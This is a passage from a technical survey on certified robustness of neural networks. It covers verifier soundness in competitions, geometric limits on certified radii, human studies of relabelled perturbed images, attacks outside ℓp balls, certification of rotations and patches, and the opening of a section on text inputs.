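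Under these rules, the regular track recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple and one for α,β-CROWN. A tool that correctly reports a violation but supplies an invalid counterexample gets the same penalty as one that reports a wrong result, so these counts can overstate the number of false proofs. Agate, whose counterexample files were faulty, had 955, including 661 on the sentence-classification benchmark. α,β-CROWN refuted 662 properties on that benchmark, so most of Agate's verdicts there were probably right.

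Of NeuralSAT's 94, 86 were on the same benchmark and the other eight were on SoundnessBench, as was α,β-CROWN's only one. The 86 and NeuralSAT's 573 accepted counterexamples add up to 659, which would be consistent with either unusable counterexamples or false proofs.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* because a false proof is hard to expose when nobody knows the right answer. They train networks to misclassify a few chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else in the surrounding balls. They then run a stronger attack and discard any problem where it finds a counterexample. A verifier's usual preliminary attack should therefore fail, so the verifier has to try to prove a false property. The original set has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The benchmark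 also includes problems without a planted counterexample so that developers cannot assume that every property is false.

In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver. The benchmark's designers had filtered out images for which an attack succeeded, so the remaining problems were poorly suited to catching false proofs.

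Even when several tools report a proof, they may all be wrong for the same reason. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple use the same library to compute bounds, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck all use the commercial solver Gurobi. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic, so all five could certify the same network and miss the same rounding error. PyRAT accounts for rounding, but its developers now promise this only for CPUs, and their 2026 entry ran on a machine with a GPU.

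A stronger check is to have the verifier write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to test. The user then has to trust only the checker. But branch-and-bound proofs can be very long, and storing and checking them takes extra work. Zhou and colleagues add that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers. The competition's organizers call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal. Such proofs would expose bugs in the search, but they would account for rounding errors in the deployed network only if the checker also modelled that network's arithmetic.

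## Inputs inside the ball whose correct label differs

A constant prediction across the ball is desirable only if the correct label is also constant there. Two short proofs show that, for any classifier, a large enough certified radius conflicts with correct labels.

### Two geometric limits

Suppose a classifier gives inputs x and y different answers and has certified radii r and s there. Let D be the distance between them. If r + s were larger than D, the point on the line from x to y at distance rD/(r + s) from x would lie inside both balls. The classifier would have to give it both answers, which is impossible. Therefore

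$$r+s\ \le\ \|x-y\|_p .$$

The small example network reaches this limit. It classifies (0.5, 0.7) and (0.5, −0.1) differently, and their exact ℓ2 distances to the boundary, 0.6 and 0.2, add up to 0.8, which is the distance between the two points.

The other proof applies to images under the ℓ∞ norm. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around every image. A classifier assigns the grey image only one label, so all the images it certifies at radius 0.5 must share that label. On CIFAR-10 this caps certified accuracy at 10%, the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the same class.

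A perturbation can obscure what an image shows at radii well below 0.5. A white pixel and a black one differ by 1, and a perturbation of size ε can reduce the difference to 1 − 2ε. The remaining difference is 0.94 at radius 8/255, 0.4 at radius 0.3 and 0.2 at radius 0.4, where a white stroke can almost disappear into a black background.

### The argument for trusting a certificate

The usual reason for wanting a certificate is an argument with three premises:

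1. The classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the ball.
2. That answer is correct at the centre.
3. The correct answer is the same everywhere in the ball.

It follows that the classifier is correct everywhere in the ball. The certificate itself proves only the first premise (rounding errors aside).

A large certified radius does not show that the classifier's answer at the centre is correct. We can check that answer against the label on a test set, but in use there is no label. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) gives an example in which a smoothed ImageNet classifier mislabels an altered photograph with a certified radius of 0.24, while the unaltered photograph has a radius of only 0.13. If the classifier was right about the original, the two images must be at least 0.37 apart, the sum of the radii, so the attack went outside the original's certified ball. But a user who sees only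 the altered image cannot tell from its radius that the label is wrong.

If the third premise fails while the other two hold, some input in the ball has a different correct label, and the certificate proves that the classifier gets it wrong. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues set out to find such inputs, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples.

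### Digits that people read differently

They used MNIST, the dataset on which networks were robust at the largest radii. To turn an 8 into another digit, such as a 3, their algorithm rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images of other digits and searches for the result closest to the 8.

For ℓ0, which counts changed pixels, it then groups the differing pixels into clusters and tries every combination of clusters. An image generator scores how much each result looks like the new digit. This step halved the number of changed pixels, to an average of 26 out of 784. For ℓ∞, the method instead moves each pixel towards the other digit by at most 0.3.

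In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues extended the experiment to radius 0.4. One of them also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. All 40 agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so any confusion came from the alterations.

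| Alteration | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The ℓ0 figure and the automated figure for radius 0.3 are somewhat uncertain. In their text, Jacobsen and colleagues report 70% agreement on a new label for only 48 and 14 of the 100 digits, respectively. The table's higher figures probably count every digit whose most common answer changed. Either way, the third premise is false for a substantial share of MNIST digits at radius 0.3 and for most at 0.4.

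### Certified and ordinary networks on the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network trained with CROWN-IBP that had a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that radius, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made examples. They call this a break of the defence, although they accept that the proof is correct. The certificate guarantees that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball, even for inputs whose correct label differs. If people would relabel 88% of all test digits, as they did in the sample of 50, then for at least 75% of the test set the network is provably wrong somewhere inside its certified ball.

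An ordinary network isn't trained to keep the same prediction throughout the ball, so it may do better on these inputs than a certified one. On the 37 automated examples that people relabelled at radius 0.4, an undefended ResNet-18 agreed with the new label 51% of the time. The certified network's prediction differed from the original label on only four of the 100 images, so it was right on at most four of the 37 (11%). A network trained against attacks at radius 0.3 was right on 16%.

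The size of this gap depends on the undefended network. In the 2019 experiment, the undefended network got every relabelled ℓ∞ digit wrong, as did most of the defended ones. On the ℓ0 digits, the defended networks have the same scores in both papers, but the undefended network's score rises from 54% to 80%. Better evidence comes from a series of networks with the same architecture that Tramèr and colleagues trained at increasing attack radii. Agreement with people fell as the training radius grew, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

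They use a toy problem to explain how a network can ignore such changes and still do well on the test set. Let the sign of x₁ = ±½ determine the correct label, and let x₂ = ±1 nearly always have the same sign in the dataset, but only because of how the data was collected and cleaned. A classifier that uses x₂ alone is almost always right on test data, and no ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.99 changes its answer. Yet changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 can flip the correct label. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may play a similar role, since it predicts the digit 8 fairly well and is robust to perturbations of 0.4.

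This also suggests that varying the irrelevant features during training could help. Networks trained on rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

### Are smaller radii safe?

One could reply that 0.4 was a bad choice of radius. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart differently labelled images are in four datasets. The last column below shows the largest radius that both images in the closest pair could have under the sum-of-radii limit.

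| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ radius | Closest training images with different labels | Largest shared radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

A handful of duplicates and very noisy images in the last two datasets were left out. One SVHN image, for example, appears twice with different labels, so its certified radius would have to be zero.

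They also prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is both accurate and robust at radius r. Moving an input by less than r keeps it within r of its own class and more than r from every other. On this evidence, nothing in the datasets prevents a classifier from being accurate and robust at the usual radii.

That does not establish the third premise, because the distances are only between images in the dataset, and the correct label can change at images outside it. By the table, every MNIST training digit could have a radius of 0.368, but people relabelled about a quarter of the hand-altered digits at 0.3. Someone has to look at the images inside the ball to find out whether a radius is safe.

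For CIFAR-10, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, judge that perturbations of 8/255 do not change the label, that some at 16/255 partly change what the image shows, and that many at 32/255 change it completely. They give examples but no study of human labellers. They add that an image's contrast affects how easily a perturbation can change its label. This fits the grey-image argument, since an image whose pixels all lie between 0.4 and 0.6 can be made uniformly grey within a radius of 0.1.

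In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) challenge the assumption that 8/255 is safe. Their best network had 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. They classed 727 as invalid because too few of the four could recognize the original class. Assuming that people would get all the other attacked images right, the team estimated human accuracy at about 90%.

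I think this shows that label changes occur at 8/255 but are uncommon. The same people misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. Most of the invalid images were merely ambiguous. In 39% of the invalid images, about 280 images or 2.8% of the test set, a majority of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. The attack targeted a network, not people, so the true share could be higher. Even so, certified accuracy at this radius is about 40% at best, and label changes explain little of the shortfall.

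Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, also describes a lecture where the audience saw two images, one of a house and one of the sea, each altered by at most 8/255, and chose from a short list of classes. Most of the audience labeled the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the attacked model did. We can't infer how common this is from an anecdote about two selected images.

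Zhang and Sun (2024) derive a much stricter limit in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. Some images have no certain label, such as a photograph that could show either a cat or the back of a dog. If robustness requires the correct label throughout the ball, no classifier can be robust at an input whose ball contains a point with an uncertain label. They note that the usual definition only requires the classifier to give the centre's label throughout the ball, and they derive a separate limit for that case. Using estimated class distributions, they calculate an upper limit of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10.

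That ceiling is probably too low. Bartoldson's network keeps 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong attack, at 8/255, the larger of the two standard CIFAR-10 radii. The ceiling could hold only if AutoAttack failed to find existing adversarial examples for at least 6% of the test images. It seems more likely that the ceiling is wrong because of errors in estimating a distribution over 3,072 pixel values.

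The ImageNet evidence is more reassuring, because certified ℓ2 radii rarely exceed 3 and the perturbations shown to change what people see are much larger. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry, using ℓ2 changes of 19 and 22. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that perturbations designed with robust networks changed about 90% of people's answers at an ℓ2 size of 30. In ℓ∞, Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, whereas the Tiny ImageNet benchmark uses a radius of 1/255.

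A ball defined by the number of changed pixels is more likely to contain inputs whose correct label differs. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) points out that a line drawing touches only about n of the n² pixels in an image but can carry meaning for people, so a classifier that sees as people do should respond to it. Jacobsen's group changed an average of 26 pixels in 28 × 28 digits, which is close to n = 28.

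Of the standard benchmarks, MNIST at radius 0.3 is the hardest to justify, yet Melis and colleagues used it in 2026, following recent practice. The best networks certify about 94% of test digits at this radius. If hand alterations within the radius would change the label people give to 26% of the digits, then at least a fifth of the test set has a certified ball containing an input that the network provably misclassifies. A higher score on this benchmark would then partly reflect a higher rate of such errors. A radius of 0.1 is easier to justify, although the experimenters did not test people at that radius.

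### Radii that follow the label

No single radius suits every image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than other pairs, and *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others. Its method therefore sets a separate radius for each training image so that the ball stays within one class.

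Methods that vary the certified radius do not necessarily solve this problem. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* trains its noise selector to predict the noise level that gives each image the largest certified radius. That radius is the distance within which the classifier's prediction provably stays the same, and the correct label may change within that distance.

A better choice of distance can't easily fix the mismatch either. If a distance always placed images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels, one example per class would be enough to classify every image by its nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With an ℓp norm, a radius small enough to exclude every label change will usually also exclude larger changes that people would ignore.

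Addepalli and colleagues instead divide the ball into images that people would still give the original label and images that they would not, and aim for the classifier to agree with people on both. During training, they use a measure of visual similarity to generate images of the first kind, and for stronger perturbations they let the network's answer shift partly towards the new class. This improved accuracy under attack at both 8/255 and 16/255, but it gives no certificate. A certificate would need a mathematical description of the set of images that people label alike, which an ℓp ball only approximates.

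Theoretical work since 2025 has tried to measure the conflict more precisely. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies a linear model with Gaussian data and counts only attacks that leave the true score unchanged. Over the range it plots, adding parameters raises one measure of error under attack and lowers another, so whether a larger model looks more robust depends on which errors one counts.

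Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider two classes and very flexible classifiers. They prove that the boundary of a classifier trained to resist perturbations of size ε lies within a distance proportional to ε or √ε of the ideal boundary, depending on how regular the ideal boundary is. Dividing ε by four therefore divides this bound by four in the first case and by two in the second.

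## Attacks outside the certified ball

An ℓp ball can contain images that people would label differently, and it leaves out many that they can hardly tell from the original. For example, adding 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image makes it slightly brighter. This change has an ℓ∞ size of 12.75/255, which is larger than the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Its ℓ2 size is 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8, which is larger than the highest radius in LipNeXt's results, 108/255 ≈ 0.42.

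Small movements cause even larger changes by these measures. If a 16 × 16 square is brighter than its background by 0.5 in all three colours, moving it one pixel to the right darkens one column of 16 pixels and brightens another, so 96 colour values change by 0.5. The change has size 0.5 in ℓ∞, 4.9 in ℓ2 and 48 in ℓ1. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that a one-pixel shift is subtle to people but large in every ℓp norm for most images.

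A bigger ball does not solve this problem. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the uniform grey image. On ImageNet, brightening every value by 0.05 has an ℓ2 size of 19.4, about the same as the change with which Tramèr's group turned a goldfinch into a pineapple. An ℓ2 ball large enough to contain the brightened image also contains images changed as much as the goldfinch was.

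### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers by rotating each image by up to 30° and shifting it by up to about a tenth of its width, or three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. People notice such a change but can usually still recognize the image. The attacker chooses only three numbers (an angle and two shifts), so it can try all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The table compares this grid search with two attacks that need less computation: one keeps the worst of ten random transformations, and the other follows the gradient for 200 steps.

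| Network | Unaltered | Gradient | Worst of ten | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 98.7% | 81.2% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 80.2% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Gradient attacks, the standard tool inside ℓp balls, were the least effective on every network because the loss has many low local maxima as the angle and shifts vary. Trying ten random combinations of these worked better and needed only the network's outputs. Cropping does not explain the failures, since the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still fell to 6.6% when a black border kept the whole image in view.

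The table also suggests that ℓp robustness is unlikely to carry over to other changes. On CIFAR-10 the ℓ∞-trained network kept only 6.0% accuracy, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary network. On MNIST it did far worse than the ordinary network because of shifts. With shifts alone its accuracy was 34%, compared with 90% for the ordinary network, while rotations alone left both at about 71% or 72%. When Engstrom and colleagues combined ℓ∞ perturbations with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy were roughly additive.

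Gilmer and colleagues found the same lack of transfer with a much cruder attack. They tested a well-known MNIST defence, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.3, by altering only background pixels at least three steps from any bright part of the digit. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy was 0%. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries.

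Robustness to one geometric change may not extend to others. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), an architectural change that makes networks much more robust to shifts does not significantly improve their robustness to rotation or scaling.

Engstrom's group improved accuracy under the grid attack by training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image and, at test time, taking a majority vote over several random transformations of the input. Accuracy rose to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. These figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a finer grid might reveal more errors.

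### Patches, physical objects and unrestricted images

In a patch attack, the attacker picks a small region of the image and changes its pixels without limit. The attacker can carry this out physically by printing the patch and sticking it on an object. The 2023 survey *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, describes stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as "speed limit 45", others that hid a stop sign from an object detector, and a dirty-looking patch on the road that interfered with lane detection.

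A patch that covers only 2% of an ImageNet image changes about 3,000 values. If each changes by 0.5, the perturbation has size 0.5 in ℓ∞ and 27 in ℓ2, both many times the usual certified radii.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attacks need not be perturbations of a given image. The defender builds a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The attacker, who has the model's code and weights, may submit any image and wins if, on even one, the model answers "bicycle" where a panel of people unanimously sees a bird, or the reverse. To stop models from always abstaining, the rules require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money.

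No existing certificate could determine the outcome of such a contest in advance. The set of all images that people would call a bird has no mathematical description, so a verifier cannot compute bounds over it. Surviving 90 days of attacks would be good evidence of robustness but not proof.

### Wrong answers with large certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for altered images that get both a wrong label and a large certified radius. Their Shadow Attack puts no limit on the ℓp norm. For a wrong class k, it searches for a perturbation δ that maximizes

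$$-L(x+\delta,k)-\lambda_c\,C(\delta)-\lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta)-\lambda_s\,D(\delta),$$

where L is a loss that is low when the classifier firmly predicts k. The other terms penalize overall colour changes (C), abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels (TV) and differences between the red, green and blue changes (D). The result tends to look like soft light and shade, which people easily overlook even when it is large in every norm.

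The attack on randomized smoothing averaged the loss L over 400 noisy copies of the image. If almost all of the copies are assigned the same wrong class, the smoothed classifier predicts that class with a large certified radius. The next table gives the average certified ℓ2 radii.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
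| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the mislabelled images had larger radii at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were larger only at σ = 0.25, and only slightly. However, the ImageNet attack tried just ten of the 999 wrong classes and might have done better with more.

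They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. On average across nine small networks, 28% of unaltered images got a correct label and a certificate, while 33% of altered images got a wrong label and a certificate. A certificate was therefore not a reliable sign that an image was unaltered.

None of this contradicts the theorems, because each certificate concerns the ball around the image that the classifier was given. In the small example network, the answer at (0.5, 0.7) is constant within an ℓ2 distance of 0.6. An attacker who lowers x₂ by 1.6, to −0.9, leaves this ball and reaches a point with the other answer, where the nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0.1), 1.0 away. If the true label has not changed, the wrong answer has a larger certificate than the right one had, even though both certificates are valid.

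The certificates do limit the attacker, who must move the input by at least the sum of the two radii. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average radii add up to 1.12, but brightening every value by about 0.02, or five steps in an 8-bit image, covers that distance.

Certificates can help an attacker who wants a small perturbation, because they show which region is not worth searching. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that uses them in its search. The attack produced norm-minimizing adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%.

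### Who would stay inside the ball?

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that research on small perturbations no longer reflected the security problems it cited as motivation. More than fifty papers on defences used essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it by at most ε in some ℓp norm. Gilmer's group asked what would limit attackers in practice and looked for a real system with each kind of limit.

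| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to tell the input from the original | None found |
| The content must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| The input must deliver a payload | Spam and malware |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

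Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the video or add a border, because viewers will put up with it, and a spammer designs the whole image from scratch. Neither attacker has any reason to keep the ℓp norm of a perturbation small. The standard example of a subtly altered stop sign doesn't justify that restriction either. An attacker who wants cars to miss the sign can knock it over or put a bag on it without knowing any machine learning, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

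Their strongest objection is the *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this easier. Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network certified at 8/255 misclassifies 43% of clean test images, compared with 9% for the same architecture with ordinary training. An attacker drawing test images at random would need about two tries on average to fool the certified network and eleven or twelve to fool the ordinary one.

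Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with this part. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. We can calculate how often that must be for Kaulen's certified networks to make fewer errors overall than the ordinary ones, assuming that attackers stay inside the ball and always defeat the ordinary networks. At radius 8/255, attackers must supply about half of all inputs. At 2/255, where certification lowers clean accuracy much less, about a tenth is enough. Either share would be high for most systems, although a wrong answer under attack may do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

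### What small-norm robustness is still good for

One reply is that ℓp robustness is necessary for broader robustness. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content may also make a tiny one, so a classifier that fails at 2/255 cannot be robust in the broader sense. This holds if the radius is small enough that the true label never changes inside the ball. But it does not show that passing an ℓp test is progress toward broader robustness. On MNIST, training for ℓ∞ robustness made a network much more vulnerable to shifts, which a broadly robust classifier must also withstand.

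Another reply is that the ball provides a test problem with a clear answer. A person has to judge what most altered images show, but researchers can assume that images inside a small ball keep the original's label, so a program can do the scoring. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the ball as a toy problem whose solution might generalize, but they object that the best solutions simply optimize the test's own metric and do not generalize to other attacks.

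That objection has held up for trained networks but not for proof methods. Li and colleagues say they concentrate on the ℓp adversary because its methods are well developed and others can extend them to different threat models. Researchers have since extended linear bounds and interval propagation in this way, and an early patch defence adapted the idea of randomized smoothing. Their argument seems the strongest of the replies if the aim is to assess certification research.

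The ball also suits some problems that involve no attacker. In *Certified geometric robustness*, a paper from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) describe the ℓ∞ ball as a model of white noise. Sensor noise fits this description because it changes every pixel by a small amount without moving anything in the image. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.8/255, all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image stay within 8/255 of their original values about 97% of the time, so a certificate at 8/255 covers nearly every noisy version of the image.

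A certificate covers far more than random noise. For a linear classifier with weights of equal size, the worst perturbation in the certified ball changes the margin about 250 times as much as typical noise does, because random changes mostly cancel. Engineers who only need to handle random noise could estimate the error rate from noisy samples with much less computation and without training for the worst case. For them, a certificate is worthwhile mainly if they cannot trust their model of the noise.

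### Certifying rotations and shifts

Certifying a different set of changes requires a mathematical description of that set, and the proof covers only the changes the description includes. Rotation is convenient because, for a given photograph, the angle θ alone determines each rotated image, so the rotated versions form a curve in pixel space. A verifier can enclose this curve much more tightly than a ball would.

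DeepG, an earlier method, and Super-DeepG, its faster successor by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, bound every pixel between two linear functions of θ:

1. Rotate the image by a few sample angles and, for each pixel, fit a straight line that lies below all the sampled values.
2. Bound how fast the gap between the pixel and its line can change with θ. Call this Lipschitz constant L.
3. Divide the range of angles into N equal parts, compute the gap at each midpoint, take the smallest, and subtract L times half the width of a part. If the result is negative, lower the line by that amount.

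The same procedure, with above and below swapped, gives a line above each pixel's value. CROWN then carries both lines through the network, with θ as the only input. The third step uses a guaranteed Lipschitz bound, which CLEVER could only estimate. The guarantee is feasible here because a few hundred samples can cover the range of a single parameter, whereas no feasible number could cover a ball in thousands of dimensions. For example, if the gap changes by at most 0.5 per degree, dividing each degree into 250 parts limits the subtracted term to 0.001, about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image.

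The method covers a wide range of angles by splitting the range into short intervals and verifying each one. The following results are for the first 100 test images of each dataset.

| Dataset | Transformation | Correct when unaltered | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 0.4 s |
| MNIST | Shift up to one pixel in each direction | 99% | 98% | 1.3 s |
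| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 1.9 s |
| Tiny ImageNet | Rotation up to 5° | – | 18% | 3.7 s |

DeepG also certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images but took about 40 minutes per image. It was slower than Super-DeepG partly because it ran on a CPU rather than a GPU. FGV, a fast interval-based method, certified only 23% on this network, no matter how finely it divided the angles. The 18% result on Tiny ImageNet is better than it looks because that network had no geometric training.

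These sets are still much smaller than the one Engstrom's group attacked, which combined rotations of up to 30° with shifts of up to three pixels. The MNIST shift result needed 100 squares, each 0.2 pixels wide. Covering the attacked set with squares of that size and one-degree rotation intervals would take 54,000 boxes. Certifying one MNIST image would then take about 12 minutes, even if each box took no longer than a square. Each additional parameter, such as scale or brightness, would multiply the number of boxes again.

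The certificate also assumes that software rotates a stored image and computes each new pixel by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels. It doesn't cover a photograph taken with a tilted camera, which has different noise and shows different things at its edges. The Airbus and ONERA group wants to verify runway detection for landing aircraft, but so far its method handles only classification.

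### Certifying against patches

A patch attacker can change a small region of the input arbitrarily, so most patch defences limit how much the final prediction can depend on any one region. Xiang and colleagues surveyed the certified defences published up to 2022 and found that they used three techniques. Only the earliest defence used one of these, interval propagation, which does not scale to ImageNet.

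The most common certified defence against adversarial patches classifies many small parts of the image separately and takes a vote. If a patch can overlap at most k of the parts, it can change at most k votes, and each changed vote reduces the right class's lead over a rival by at most two. The prediction is therefore safe if the right class leads by more than 2k votes. This bound also comes from dividing a margin by a rate of change, with votes in place of scores. But small parts contain little information, and these defences classify only 50% to 70% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, compared with over 80% for undefended classifiers.

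PatchCleanser instead covers parts of the image with masks, which are large and numerous enough that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is. It classifies the image once under each mask and, if all the predictions agree, returns that prediction. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose prediction is in dispute, adds each possible second mask in turn, and accepts the first prediction only if no second mask changes it.

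An image gets a certificate if the classifier labels its unaltered version correctly under every pair of masks. This is enough because, if an attacker adds a patch, the mask that hides it leaves exactly the same picture as it would on the unaltered image. The classifier's answer under that mask is therefore correct, and no second mask changes it. The classifier may give a wrong answer under a mask that misses the patch, but one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct answer. The defence rejects the wrong answer because of this disagreement.

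The proof treats the classifier as a black box, so it works with large modern networks. PatchCleanser loses only about one percentage point of clean accuracy on ImageNet, a much smaller loss than with any ℓ∞ certificate. However, the best defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended classifier, which is a problem for a moving car. As of early 2023, most certificates also assumed a single patch covering around 2% of the pixels. An attacker can put up two stickers, and one sticker fills more of the image as the car approaches.

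### Camera motion and learned sets of changes

The verification competition described by Ladner and colleagues includes MetaRoom, a benchmark for robustness to small movements of an indoor robot's camera. Its designers scanned rooms as dense clouds of points, computed what the camera would see from slightly different positions, and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier must prove that a network with four or six layers, which chooses among 20 labels, gives the same label to every 32 × 56 image within those limits.

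The movements are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres forwards or backwards, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Covering one centimetre of travel would take 500 such problems. One likely reason is that the benchmark keeps only a separate range for each pixel, and discards the fact that all the pixels depend on a single number, the camera's position. Super-DeepG keeps that connection and can handle rotations tens of thousands of times larger, although it rotates flat images rather than a three-dimensional room.

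When nobody can write a formula for a change to an input, a generator trained on examples can replace the formula. Another of the competition's benchmarks uses a network that takes an MNIST digit and a short list of numbers and produces a sheared version of the digit. This generator is joined to a classifier, and the task is to determine whether the label stays the same for every list of numbers in a small ball. The ball is in the generator's input space, where a small distance can correspond to a large change in the pixels. A benchmark for aircraft taxiing similarly replaces a camera image with four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings.

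Existing verifiers can handle such problems without modification because the generator just adds layers to the network, and its small number of inputs makes it practical to divide the input region. The proof covers every image the generator can produce from the permitted inputs, but nobody has proved that these images include the sheared digits or taxiway views that a deployed system would receive.

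## Text inputs and large language models

An image can change slightly in every pixel, but text can only change by whole *tokens*, the words and word pieces that a language model takes as input. The model converts tokens into lists of numbers, but an ℓp ball around those numbers poorly describes the edits that keep a sentence's meaning.

"Is this a machine" paraphrases "are you a robot", while "are you a doctor" has a different meaning. The simplest numerical code gives every word in the vocabulary its own coordinate at each position, which is 1 if the word appears there and 0 otherwise.

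| Compared with "are you a robot" | Words changed | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "are you a doctor" | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| "is this a machine" | 3 | 6 | 2.45 | 1 |

Any ball around the four-word input that contains the paraphrase also contains the question about doctors. "Hey, are you a robot" has five words, so no ball around that input contains it.

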